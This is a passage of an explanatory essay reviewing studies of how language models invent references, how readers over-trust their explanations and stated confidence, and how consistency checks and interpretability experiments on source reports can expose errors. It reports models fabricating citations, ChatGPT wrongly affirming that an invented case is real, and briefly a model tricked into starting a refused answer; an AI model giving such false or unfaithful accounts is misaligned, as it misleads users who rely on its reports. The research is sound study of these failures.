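In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 Americans read a model's explanation of its answer to a question and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The explanations came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. The researchers chose questions on which the models ranged from unsure to confident, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. They also measured each model's internal confidence, which participants did not see. For multiple-choice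 questions, this was the probability the model assigned to the answer it chose.

People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. In a second experiment, 179 of the participants saw explanations in three lengths, with wording that expressed low, medium or high confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, though the answers were no more accurate. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people were better at judging its accuracy and at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal confidence therefore contained useful information about their reliability that their ordinary explanations left out.

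These models are now old, but that matters less because the finding is about readers. A bigger limitation is that most participants had no expertise in the subjects of the multiple-choice questions, so they had little to rely on besides the explanation. Many people who ask a chatbot for facts are in the same position.

Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT. One participant said that the more explanation ChatGPT gave, the more they could rely on it. In the main experiment, 308 people answered difficult factual questions using responses from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with clickable links to sources.

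Explanations made people rely more on Theta's answers, both right and wrong. Sources increased reliance on right answers, though by less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. This last result is less certain because the contradictions arose naturally, in three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers, and those three may have differed from the rest in other ways.

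The finding about sources does not justify ChatGPT's reply to Schwartz, because Theta's sources were links that participants could open, whereas ChatGPT only named two databases. Although the experiment did not test this, a named source that nobody looks up may work more like an explanation, making an answer seem better supported without giving the reader a way to discover that it isn't.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high school graduates to judge answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow the problems but mostly could not solve them. Each person saw eight answers from the model DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly. There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers, and each of the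 other four also saw a different kind of explanation. A reasoning trace is the text that a model generates before its final answer, as if working through the problem.

| What readers saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
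| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", but their figures support only part of this. Both made people accept more answers, mostly right ones. People accepted wrong answers no more often when shown traces, and about four percentage points more often when shown one-sided arguments. Since each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, that difference is roughly four judgements and could easily be chance.

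It is clearer that readers judged badly whatever they saw. People who read a one-sided argument accepted 74% of right answers and 58% of wrong ones, so their acceptance was weak evidence that an answer was right, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.3.

The researchers also asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments and 56.5% of the reasoning traces. A different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the one-sided arguments after DeepSeek-R1 had answered, so they played no part in producing the answers. Yet participants found them the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached those answers. The reasoning traces may not be faithful either, but DeepSeek-R1 did generate them on the way to its answers. The result is strong evidence that readers cannot tell a faithful account from a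 plausible one by how enlightening it feels.

### Detail as a cue to truth

People respond to detail in much the same way when they judge other people. In *Trivial Persuasion in the Courtroom* (1989), the psychologists Brad Bell and Elizabeth Loftus had mock jurors read about a criminal trial in which an eyewitness gave more or less detail. The more detailed testimony carried more weight, even when the extra details had nothing to do with the culprit. This seems to have been partly because jurors took the details as a sign of a good memory.

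This inference has some basis. Someone who remembers what a bystander was buying was probably there and paying attention. According to the source monitoring framework, people also use detail to judge their own memories, since memories of real events tend to contain more sights, sounds and surroundings than memories of imagined ones. In *Cues to Deception* (2003), Bella DePaulo and colleagues pooled results from more than a hundred samples of people and found that lies were on average less detailed than truthful statements. The difference was modest, so even in people, detail is only weak evidence that a statement is truthful.

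It does so partly because inventing details is difficult and risky for a person. A liar has to think of them, keep them consistent with the rest of the story and remember them if someone asks again. Other people could also check them, and research by Galit Nahari, Aldert Vrij and others suggests that liars tend to avoid checkable details for this reason. A witness who volunteers a date, a place and a name takes a risk that an honest witness has less reason to fear.

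Hardly any of this holds for a language model. It can generate a false docket number as easily as a true one, either takes only a few more words than "a federal court has held", and it faces no penalty for perjury. In Schwartz's case, the model supplied the kind of checkable detail that a human liar would have reason to leave out. A lawyer who invented a case and cited it by volume and page would be taking an absurd risk, so other lawyers can reasonably treat a precise citation as a sign that its author has seen the case. That inference fails for a program that gives precise citations whether or not it has encountered the case.

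Training may make this worse. Kim and colleagues point out that people tend to prefer longer and more detailed explanations, and that developers often adjust models to produce responses that people prefer. If so, models give details partly because readers like them, and would do so whether or not they know the fact. Researchers have to measure whether a given model still gives more detail about the facts it knows, since experience with human witnesses is no guide to this.

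### When explanations help readers catch errors

Some researchers have argued that explanations should help people spot wrong answers, because a bad argument can reveal that an answer is wrong. This can work even if the explanation does not faithfully describe how the model reached its answer, since a reader who can follow the reasoning may find a mistake in it.

The experiments lend this some support. Palod and colleagues asked participants to judge whether answers were correct. Half of the answers were, so guessing would have scored 50%. Participants who thought they might solve a problem given more time were right 64% of the time when they saw arguments for and against the answer, 52% when they saw a summary of the reasoning trace, and 47% when they saw only the answer. Those who said they could not solve the problem were right 59% of the time with a reasoning trace, 51% with a one-sided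 argument, and 47% with only the answer.

People who said they already knew the answer did best with no explanation, scoring 80%, and scored only 62% when they saw arguments on both sides. The exact figures deserve little weight, because the groups must have been small, with 25 people's judgements divided three ways, and the participants placed themselves in them. The general pattern is still believable, since someone who already knows the answer gains little from an argument about it, while someone with partial knowledge needs the argument and has some means of testing it.

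Arguments against an answer help for a different reason from arguments for it. A model can usually write a fluent case for a wrong answer, so a fluent case is weak evidence that the answer is right. A reader who also sees the case against can compare the two, which may favour the truth. In the table above, showing both cases was the only format that noticeably lowered acceptance of wrong answers, by about seven percentage points, while also raising acceptance of right ones. With groups of 25, even that difference could be due to chance.

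The help that Kim and colleagues found also came from links readers could open and contradictions they could notice, both of which they could use to challenge the answer. The Varghese opinion contained such contradictions, and Castel remarked that reading only its opening passages would have revealed them. LoDuca, who signed the brief, had not read any of the cases in it. He testified that he had reviewed the brief for "flow" and large grammatical errors, a review that fluent text from a language model will usually pass.

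## Questioning a model about its references in separate conversations

Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, and it said yes. He might have learned more by asking in three new conversations which judges had decided it. A model trained on enough text about a real *Varghese* should name the same judges every time, whereas one that made them up would probably name different ones.

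In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested a version of this idea on references to computer science books and papers. ("Hallucinating" is the field's usual word for making things up.) They borrowed it from advice on police interviewing, which is to question witnesses separately and ask each one to describe what the suspect was holding, because a witness who saw nothing can still say yes when asked whether the suspect had a gun in the right hand.

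### Direct and indirect questions

The researchers picked 200 topics at random from a standard classification of computer science. They asked each of six models for five existing references on each topic, which gave 1,000 titles per model. They then searched the web for each exact title and labelled it invented if the search found nothing. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each agreed with the search on at least 99.

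Next, the researchers questioned each model about the titles it had generated. For the direct question, they asked whether the work exists, sampled ten answers, and used the share of yeses as the score. For the indirect question, they asked in three separate conversations who wrote the work. They then had the same model estimate how much each pair of author lists overlapped, and averaged the estimates.

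One of the titles was "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey". In one conversation, the model named Mark Braverman, Ankit Garg, Denis Pankratov and Omri Weinstein as its authors. In another, it named Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai. These are real researchers in theoretical computer science, so either list would look convincing by itself, but the two lists have no names in common.

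Agrawal and colleagues published the final version of their paper in March 2024, and all six models they tested are now outdated. The share of invented titles was 46.8% for GPT-4, 59.6% for ChatGPT and 73.6% for GPT-3. Among Meta's open Llama 2 models, it was 66.2% for the largest, 76.7% for the middle one and 68.3% for the smallest.

The researchers compared the two kinds of question by the probability that a randomly chosen real title scores higher than a randomly chosen invented one, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For GPT-4, the indirect question (0.878) and the plainest direct question (0.887) were effectively tied. The indirect question did better for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2. Neither kind worked well on the weaker models, but combining the two gave the best results for every model.

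The tie for GPT-4 shows that asking a model whether a reference exists can be useful. However, the researchers used the share of yeses over ten independent answers, while Schwartz had only the answers from a single conversation. He was also using ChatGPT, for which the indirect question worked better. Direct questions tended to fail on made-up titles that sounded plausible, such as a survey of a well-known topic that nobody has surveyed.

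### How much agreement is worth

Agrawal and colleagues also list the indirect-question scores of 30 random real titles and 30 random invented ones for GPT-4 and ChatGPT. We can use these scores to compute likelihood ratios like those introduced earlier, with "the work is real" in place of "the model knows the fact".

| Model | Overlap between author lists | Real titles | Invented titles | Likelihood ratio |
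|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Complete | 19 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 19 |
| GPT-4 | Partial | 9 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 3 |
| GPT-4 | None | 2 of 30 | 26 of 30 | 0.08 |
| ChatGPT | Complete | 11 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 11 |
| ChatGPT | Partial | 11 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 1.8 |
| ChatGPT | None | 8 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 0.35 |

Accepting a title only if the overlap is complete corresponds to the strictest point on the published detection curve. Before any questioning, a title from GPT-4 had a 53% chance of being real. After three short questions, and without any outside source, that chance rises to 96% if the overlap is complete and falls to 8% if there is none.

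The figure of 19 is rough because it rests on a single invented title. If three invented titles had shown complete overlap instead of one, the ratio would be about 6 and the probability 88%. The labels are also imperfect. When the researchers searched by hand, they found a work with exactly the same title as one of GPT-4's 30 "invented" titles.

Disagreement between ChatGPT's author lists is weaker evidence that a title is made up. The lists had nothing in common for 8 of the 30 real titles, so a title whose lists didn't overlap still had a 19% chance of being real. A less capable model can apparently reproduce a book's title but not its authors. So the test's value has to be measured for each model.

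### Why the conversations have to be separate

If a user asks for a work's authors twice in the same conversation, the first list is in the model's context when it answers again, and the model tends to repeat it. The two lists will then usually agree whether or not the work exists, so the likelihood ratio for agreement falls towards 1.

Some evidence of this pull comes from studying a model's internal activity. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes features in its model Claude that favour text consistent with what the model has already written. (A feature is a pattern of internal activity that researchers can match to a concept.) In one test, the model was tricked into starting an answer it would normally refuse to give, and it changed course only after finishing the sentence. That test looked at a single reply, but the pull probably persists from one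 reply to the next.

Opening a new conversation does not guarantee independent answers. A model picks each word partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the most likely word, so three new conversations would produce nearly identical lists even for a work that doesn't exist. Agrawal and colleagues used a temperature of 1, which lets answers vary. An earlier answer could also influence a later one if the chat product uses past conversations, or if the user mentions names from the first answer when asking for the second.

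### When the author question misleads

Some invented titles get consistent authors because they resemble real ones. GPT-4 invented the title *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*, and in all three conversations it named Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman, who wrote a real textbook called *Introduction to Operations Research*. For an invented title beginning "Exploratory Data Analysis", two of the three answers were John Tukey, who wrote the classic book of that name. The one invented GPT-4 title with complete overlap in the table was also close to a real one. In these cases, the model's answers drew on what it knew about a different book.

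The opposite error, rejecting a real reference, occurs with obscure works. "Concurrent Separation Logic for Pipelined Parallelization" is a real title, but GPT-4 gave author lists for it that had nothing in common. Agrawal and colleagues consider this error less harmful for most purposes than trusting an invented reference.

Even a correct and consistent author list only helps to establish that the work exists. It doesn't show that the model can reproduce the work's content, or that the work supports the claim attached to it. The *Varghese* opinion misquoted a genuine Supreme Court case, and asking who decided that case would not have revealed the error. It would be better to ask about the content, such as what a study measured and in how many people. For facts in general, the researchers similarly suggest asking repeatedly for "notable, distinguishing details" and comparing the answers.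 Consistent details would be evidence that the model has learned about the content.

### Comparing whole answers

Other researchers have applied the same reasoning to factual answers in general. Two months before Agrawal and colleagues released their work, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages about real people and things. Human readers judged only 27% of the sentences accurate. For each passage, the researchers had GPT-3 write 20 more on the same subject, then checked how well these supported each sentence of the original. In the simplest version, a language model judges whether each new passage supports the sentence, and the sentence's score is the share of passages that don't. These scores identified false sentences better than methods based on the probabilities GPT-3 had given to its own words.

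Answers with the same meaning can be worded differently, which makes them harder to compare. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) had a model answer a question ten times and grouped the answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do. In the simpler version of the method, if a share *p*ᵢ of the answers falls into group *i*, the semantic entropy is −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ. It is 0 if all ten answers mean the same thing, 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings, and 2.30 if all ten differ in meaning.

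Semantic entropy scored 0.79 at telling wrong answers from right ones on the measure that Agrawal and colleagues used, averaged over 30 combinations of models and tasks. Asking the model to judge its own answer scored 0.70. Semantic entropy still makes mistakes when grouping answers by meaning. One model, asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The method treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer.

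A larger problem is that a model can be wrong in the same way every time. Agrawal and colleagues cite the myth that people use only 10% of their brains as an example. If the training data repeats a falsehood often enough, a model may repeat it in every conversation. Farquhar acknowledged this in the University of Oxford's announcement (2024): "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

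In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how poorly semantic entropy detects errors that a model repeats. They had models answer each question 15 more times and separated the errors that stayed the same from those that varied. With four small and medium-sized open models, semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied, but only between 0.36 and 0.54 on errors that stayed the same. Scores can fall below 0.5 because an error that never varies has the lowest possible entropy, while some right answers vary a little.

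In the model families studied, larger models made far fewer errors that varied from one answer to the next, but about as many that stayed the same. If newer models follow this pattern, then as models improve, agreement between answers will become weaker evidence that they are right, because a larger share of the remaining errors will be consistent. A better model's answer is still more likely to be right, but we learn less by repeating the question.

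Asking a different model can help. When Qwen2.5-14B consistently gave a wrong answer, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake only 9.6% of the time. That figure comes from one pair of models answering trivia and science questions. I expect more overlap on popular myths, which every developer's training data is likely to contain.

### How often models invent references in 2026

Rates of fabricated references have fallen since 2023 but remain high when models work from memory. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, took 69 passages from published papers, removed one reference from each and asked 26 models to supply it without searching the web. Overall, 55.4% of responses named a work that the researchers could not find in any of four large indexes. For the five models first released in 2026, the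 figure was 35.3%, and only 31.8% of their responses were correct in every detail checked.

That 35.3% and GPT-4's 46.8% come from different tasks, so comparing them doesn't show that little has changed. Agrawal and colleagues let models choose any work on a topic, including famous textbooks, whereas these models had to fill a particular gap in a passage. In 50 of the 69 passages, the published paper had cited a work that doesn't exist, so a real one that fitted may have been hard to find.

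The models also differed widely. Ministral 3B, a very small model, invented 98.4% of its references. Claude Opus 4.8 invented the lowest share, 10.2%, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 got every detail right most often, in 54.6% of its responses, followed by GPT-5.5 with 48.1%.

Many references to real papers contained invented author names. Among references that named a real paper and gave a working identifier for it, the journal was right 97.1% of the time and the year 95.8%, but the list of authors only 51.7%. The model typically got the first author right and made up the others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 identified real papers about equally often, but Sonnet named the authors correctly for 28.7% of them and Opus for 78.7%.

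If a model makes up new co-authors for a real paper each time it is asked, complete overlap is too strict a test, and anyone using the indirect question today may do better to compare only the first authors. Topaz and colleagues didn't repeat their questions in a way that would settle this.

Models that can search the web invent fewer sources, though the measure is different. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the web links in answers from ten systems, most of them released in 2025 or earlier. They counted between 3% and 13% of the links as invented, meaning that the link was dead and the Wayback Machine, a large web archive, had no record of it.

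Two of the systems were deep research agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports. Together, they invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight simpler systems. The 10.7% mostly reflects Google's agent, which supplied nearly three quarters of the two agents' links and invented 13.3% of its own. OpenAI's agent invented only 3.5%, a smaller share than most of the simpler systems. How an agent handles its sources seems to matter more than how many it cites.

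The same researchers gave three models a tool that checks whether a link works. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When an outside check is this easy, there is little reason to rely on questioning the model, though a working link still might not support the claim.

Invented references also appear in scientific papers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Typing errors and gaps in the databases had always made some references impossible to match to a real work, so the researchers counted only the increase since language models became common. They estimate that papers from 2025 in four large collections contain 146,932 invented references, assuming the trend up to August continued for the rest of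 the year.

When the invented references named real people, those people had published 68.8% more papers than the people who wrote comparable real references. Models seem to give well-known names in the field, as GPT-4 did with Tukey. This is a reason for caution about the author question, because a model could easily guess the same famous name three times in a row.

### Familiar names and missing facts

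If a model answers so differently about real and invented works, its internal processing presumably differs too. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found internal patterns that indicate whether a model recognises a name. By altering these patterns, they could make a model refuse questions about people it knew, or invent facts about people it didn't.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how this works in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. When they asked it which sport Michael Batkin plays, it did not recognise the name and replied that it could find no record of such a person. They found a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the model something. When they asked about the basketball player Michael Jordan instead,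 features for known people and known answers became active and suppressed these features, and the model answered "Basketball".

To test this explanation, they switched on the "known answer" features while the model processed the question about Batkin. The model stopped declining to answer and named a sport seemingly at random, sometimes chess.

The same mechanism can fail without anyone interfering. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined, without any suppression, when they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous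 researcher on their own team.

So recognising the person was enough to make the model answer, even though it couldn't reliably recall a paper by that person. Asking in a new conversation who wrote the ImageNet paper would probably have exposed the mistake, because the paper is so well known that the model would likely name its real authors.

The evidence for this mechanism is good but incomplete. The researchers had to change the features by large amounts to get these effects, and switching on the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan. They say they have probably found only part of the mechanism. They also chose to present examples where their method worked, and the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

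A study of a different family of models shows that a model can recognise a name yet know little about the person. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, asked four small Polish models about 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 who do not exist. A simple measure of the models' internal activity before they began to answer separated the famous names from the invented ones almost perfectly, even in the smallest model. Yet that model did not give a fully correct answer about any of the famous athletes, and the largest did so for only 19. A common error was to identify the person correctly but add a false achievement, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski. The grading was strict and sometimes penalised answers that were cut short, but even under a more lenient standard the smallest model answered correctly about only 6 of the famous athletes.

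The models had the information needed to tell an invented athlete from a famous one, but in 2,520 answers about all three groups, they declined to answer only twice and hedged only once.

Brzezinka also tried semantic entropy. It was worse than the internal measure at separating famous athletes from invented ones, but better at separating right answers about famous athletes from wrong ones, with scores of up to 0.87. A model can recognise Lewandowski every time and still name a different trophy in each answer, so it makes sense that asking repeatedly tests the particular fact better than recognition of the name does.

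### Confidence in words and numbers

Asking the model how sure it is would be much simpler. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues had models judge whether their own answers were true and whether they knew the answer to a question at all. According to Brzezinka's summary, the models could largely predict whether they knew. Agrawal and colleagues based their direct questions partly on this work. Later studies were less encouraging about the confidence a model states in its reply. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that Miao Xiong and colleagues found that this confidence was too high across models and subjects and that no single way of asking fixed the problem.

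ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 commercial models from 2025 and 2026. Each model answered 200 new multiple-choice questions and gave the probability, from 0 to 100%, that its answer was right. Some questions needed calculation or spatial reasoning. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for something the model could not know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

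They scored the models with the Brier score, which is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. An answer with a stated probability of 90% scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Guessing at random among four options, with a stated probability of 25% each time, scores 0.1875 on average.

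The best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing with honest confidence, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, though it was one of the newest. It was badly overconfident on the questions about words in books. These questions resemble references because their answers are arbitrary details that cannot be worked out.

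The tie with the volunteer makes the models look slightly better at judging their own answers than they are, because the Brier score also rewards being right. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. If it had given 82.7% as its confidence every time, it would have scored 0.143, so varying its confidence reduced its score by about 28% (lower is better). The volunteer answered 70.5% correctly and would have scored 0.208 the same way, so varying confidence cut that score in half. One volunteer is a small sample, but this person seems to have been better than the model at telling which answers to doubt.

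Small models are much worse. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with three to nine billion parameters state nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether they are right or wrong. Because they state this confidence with almost every answer, it has a likelihood ratio close to 1, however high the percentage.

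The model may still contain the information needed for a better estimate. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models have a well-calibrated internal signal of whether an answer is accurate, but that this signal is almost unrelated to the one behind their stated confidence. When the researchers adjusted the second signal to match the first, the stated confidence became considerably more accurate. This fits the finding by Steyvers and colleagues that models' ordinary explanations leave out useful information about their reliability.

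A model can also signal doubt by declining to answer, but declining often does not guarantee that the references it does give are reliable. In the test by Topaz and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 declined to answer for half of the missing references, and 21.3% of the references it did give were invented. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever declined, and 13.0% of its references were invented.

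## Asking whether an answer came from a document or from memory

When a user supplies a document, the model may answer from the document or from memory. The user may want to know which, especially if the document is newer than the model's training data or contradicts that data. The simplest way to find out is to ask the model. Its reply is a source report, a statement that the answer came from the document or from the model's own knowledge.

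In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) studied how models report whether an answer came from a document or from memory. They had a model answer a question, altered part of its stored internal state, and then asked where the answer had come from. If the alteration changes the report, the report depends on the altered part.

### Paris, Tokyo and four kinds of document

The researchers used 155 simple facts of eight kinds, such as capitals, chemical symbols and who wrote a book. For each fact, they wrote seven one-sentence documents. One stated the fact, two stated a false version of it, two stated a true fact about something else, and two contained nothing relevant. They tested four open models, OLMo-3-7B, Qwen3-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Qwen3-32B, whose names give their approximate size in billions of parameters. They told each model to use a relevant document even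 if it conflicted with the model's own knowledge, and otherwise to answer from that knowledge. After each answer, they made the model name its source as either "context" (the document) or "knowledge".

| Document | Answer to "What is the capital of France?" | Source report | Is the answer true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of France is Paris." | Paris | Context | Yes |
| "The capital of France is Tokyo." | Tokyo | Context | No |
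| "The capital of Canada is Ottawa." | Paris | Knowledge | Yes |
| "Snow melted slowly on the hills." | Paris | Knowledge | Yes |

In the Tokyo example, the model's answer is false, but its report that the answer came from the document is correct, because a model that knows the capital of France could hardly have got "Tokyo" from anywhere else. The model does know the capital, since the researchers used only facts that it could recall when the document was no help. So a model can know a fact, give a false answer about it, and still correctly report where that answer came from. The user can then use the report to trace the mistake to the document.

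The "knowledge" answers in the table are all true because of how the researchers chose the facts, so the table also doesn't show that such answers are safer. If a model had only the sentence about snow in its context and a user asked when the small-town bridge opened, the model might well invent a year and correctly report that the year had not come from the document.

### How a model stores what it has read

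A model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes each one through a stack of layers. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) explains that each layer computes three lists of numbers for a token, called its query, key and value. The layer compares the current token's query with earlier tokens' keys. The better an earlier token's key matches, the more of its value goes into the calculation for the current token. Information from a document can reach the start of the model's answer in this way.

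According to Real Python's *key-value cache (KV cache)*, a token's key and value never change once the model has computed them. The software therefore saves them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them for every new token.

Above the first layer, a token's key and value also depend on the text before it, so the question "What is the capital of France?" leaves different numbers in the cache after a sentence about Paris than after one about snow. By editing the cache, the researchers could swap these numbers without changing the words of the question.

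The researchers considered three ways a model might arrive at its report. It might reread the document to check whether the answer is there. It might compare the answer with what it knows and report "knowledge" if the two agree. Or it might read a trace, which is information about the source that it left in the cache while answering. The unedited conversations already suggest that comparison with knowledge isn't the full explanation, because "Paris" agrees with what the model knows whichever document it has seen, yet the report varies.

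### Changing the document after the answer

If models reread the document when reporting where an answer came from, changing the document should change the report. After a model had read that the capital of France is Tokyo and answered "Tokyo", the researchers either deleted the document from the cache or replaced it with an irrelevant fact, leaving the stored question and answer unchanged. All four models still reported "context" every time. In the opposite test, a model answered "Paris" from memory, and the researchers then inserted a document stating that the capital is Paris. None of the reports changed to "context".

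The models could quote the replacement documents when asked, so they were able to read them. Deleting the document was a slightly less clean test, because when the researchers asked Qwen3-32B to repeat a deleted document, it reconstructed the sentence from its own answer about a quarter of the time.

### Moving the stored question and answer

The next test kept the document and replaced the stored keys and values of the question and answer. Suppose a model answers "Paris" in one conversation after reading a supporting document, and in another after reading about snow. The researchers copied the keys and values from the first conversation into the second. The text of the snow conversation didn't change, but the model now reported "context". Copying them in the other direction made a model report "knowledge" even though the supporting document was still in the conversation.

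This happened in every eligible conversation on all four models. As a control, the researchers copied from conversations with the same kind of document, and no reports changed. The document and the answer stayed the same in these tests, so rereading the document and checking the answer against memory cannot fully explain the reports, even together. Both may still contribute to the trace while the model is answering.

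Copying only the question had less consistent effects. Qwen3-8B had read that the capital was Tokyo and answered "Tokyo". The researchers then replaced its stored question with one from a conversation that had a neutral document, leaving the visible text unchanged. In every eligible case, the model's source report changed from correct to false, and it now said "Tokyo" came from its own knowledge. In 97% of cases, it could still find "Tokyo" in the document when asked. The same edit changed only about a quarter of Qwen3-32B's reports.

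Afendulev and colleagues repeated both tests with paragraphs adapted from Wikipedia, which are closer to what people give models to read. When they removed or replaced a false document, between 98.4% and 100% of "context" reports stayed the same. When they moved the stored question and answer together, between 97.2% and 100% of reports matched the moved pair.

### Steering the report

The researchers then looked for the part of the cache that carries the trace, using the two smaller models. In each layer, they averaged the stored values of the question and answer over conversations with a supporting document, and subtracted the same average for conversations with an irrelevant one. The difference is a direction, *d*. They added *αd* to a stored value *V* to push the report towards "context", or subtracted it to push the report towards "knowledge", where *α* sets the strength of the push.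 They tested the directions on different kinds of fact from those used to fit them. For example, they fitted directions on capitals, continents, languages and chemical symbols, and tested them on authors, painters, composers and inventors.

With *α* set to 3, steering reversed 98.9% to 100% of reports, depending on the model and the kind of document. Steering with random directions of the same size reversed at most 1.1%. At the settings the researchers checked, the models could still repeat their answers and quote their documents, so steering had not just disrupted their access to the conversation.

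A push of three times the natural difference might create a state that never occurs in ordinary use. At the natural difference (*α* = 1), steering reversed 43% of reports in the most favourable case and none in several others. Another test avoids this problem by amplifying nothing. The researchers again moved the stored question and answer between conversations, but restored the part of the keys and values that lay along the fitted directions to its previous values. The share of reports that changed fell from 100% to 1.1% for OLMo-3-7B and to zero for Qwen3-8B. When they moved only that part, 97.9% of reports changed for OLMo-3-7B and 100% for Qwen3-8B.

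That part made up between 12% and 36% of the squared size of the difference between the two conversations' caches, depending on the model and on whether the comparison uses keys or values. Moving other parts of about the same size changed almost no reports. A small share of the difference between the caches therefore accounts for nearly all of the effect on the report.

So far, the researchers had edited the cache only after the model had answered, so the answer could not change. They also tried steering the model against its instructions while it read the question and wrote its answer. When they told models to trust a document that named Tokyo but steered them towards memory, OLMo-3-7B switched to the remembered answer 71% of the time and Qwen3-8B 51%. When they warned models that the document might be wrong but steered them towards it, OLMo-3-7B switched to the document's answer 85% of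 the time and Qwen3-8B 73%.

Random directions switched at most 4.1% of answers, except when OLMo-3-7B was steered towards the document, where they switched 24%. Steering changes the source of an answer less reliably than it changes the model's report of that source. Still, the same directions affect both, which suggests that the trace is related to how the model chooses between document and memory.

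### What the trace records

These experiments show that a model's source report depends on something it stored while answering, but they do not show what that stored information represents. It may indicate that the model used the document, or only that a relevant document was available. The difference matters when a document supports an answer the model would have given anyway. In the conversations where the document correctly named Paris, nobody knows whether "Paris" came from the document, from memory or from both. The researchers expected the models to report "context" and discarded conversations with any other report, and the models could not answer "both".

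For three of the four models, copying the stored question alone changed at least 75% of reports, while copying the answer alone changed at most 3%. Much of the trace therefore seems to exist before the model writes its answer, as one would expect if the trace records that relevant evidence is available. But the text that the researchers counted as the question ran up to the first word of the answer, so the model may already have settled on an answer by that point.

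The researchers also kept the false document in context while telling the model either to trust it or to prefer its own knowledge, so the same evidence was available whether the model answered "Tokyo" or "Paris". They fitted new directions to this contrast, after subtracting the effect that the instructions had with an irrelevant document. Steering the stored answer along these directions removed every "context" report that Qwen3-8B gave about false documents, and 72% of OLMo-3-7B's. This suggests that the trace records more than whether evidence was available. However, the answers also differed, so the directions may partly reflect the difference between "Tokyo" and "Paris".

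Sarkar's argument assumes that a model explaining an answer has no access to what produced it. In these experiments, the models had access to at least some of it. But anyone reading the unedited conversations could have given the same reports by checking whether the document contained the answer. To show that a model's report is worth more than an outsider's guess, researchers would need cases in which the document contains the answer but the model answered from memory instead.

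Afendulev and colleagues also did not measure how often source reports are right in general. They kept only conversations that began with the expected answer and report, so their percentages apply only to those. For most models and kinds of document, between 92% and 100% of conversations qualified. The exception was OLMo-3-7B with irrelevant facts, where 81% to 82% qualified, mainly because the model refused to answer. Source reports therefore seem usually right in cases this easy.

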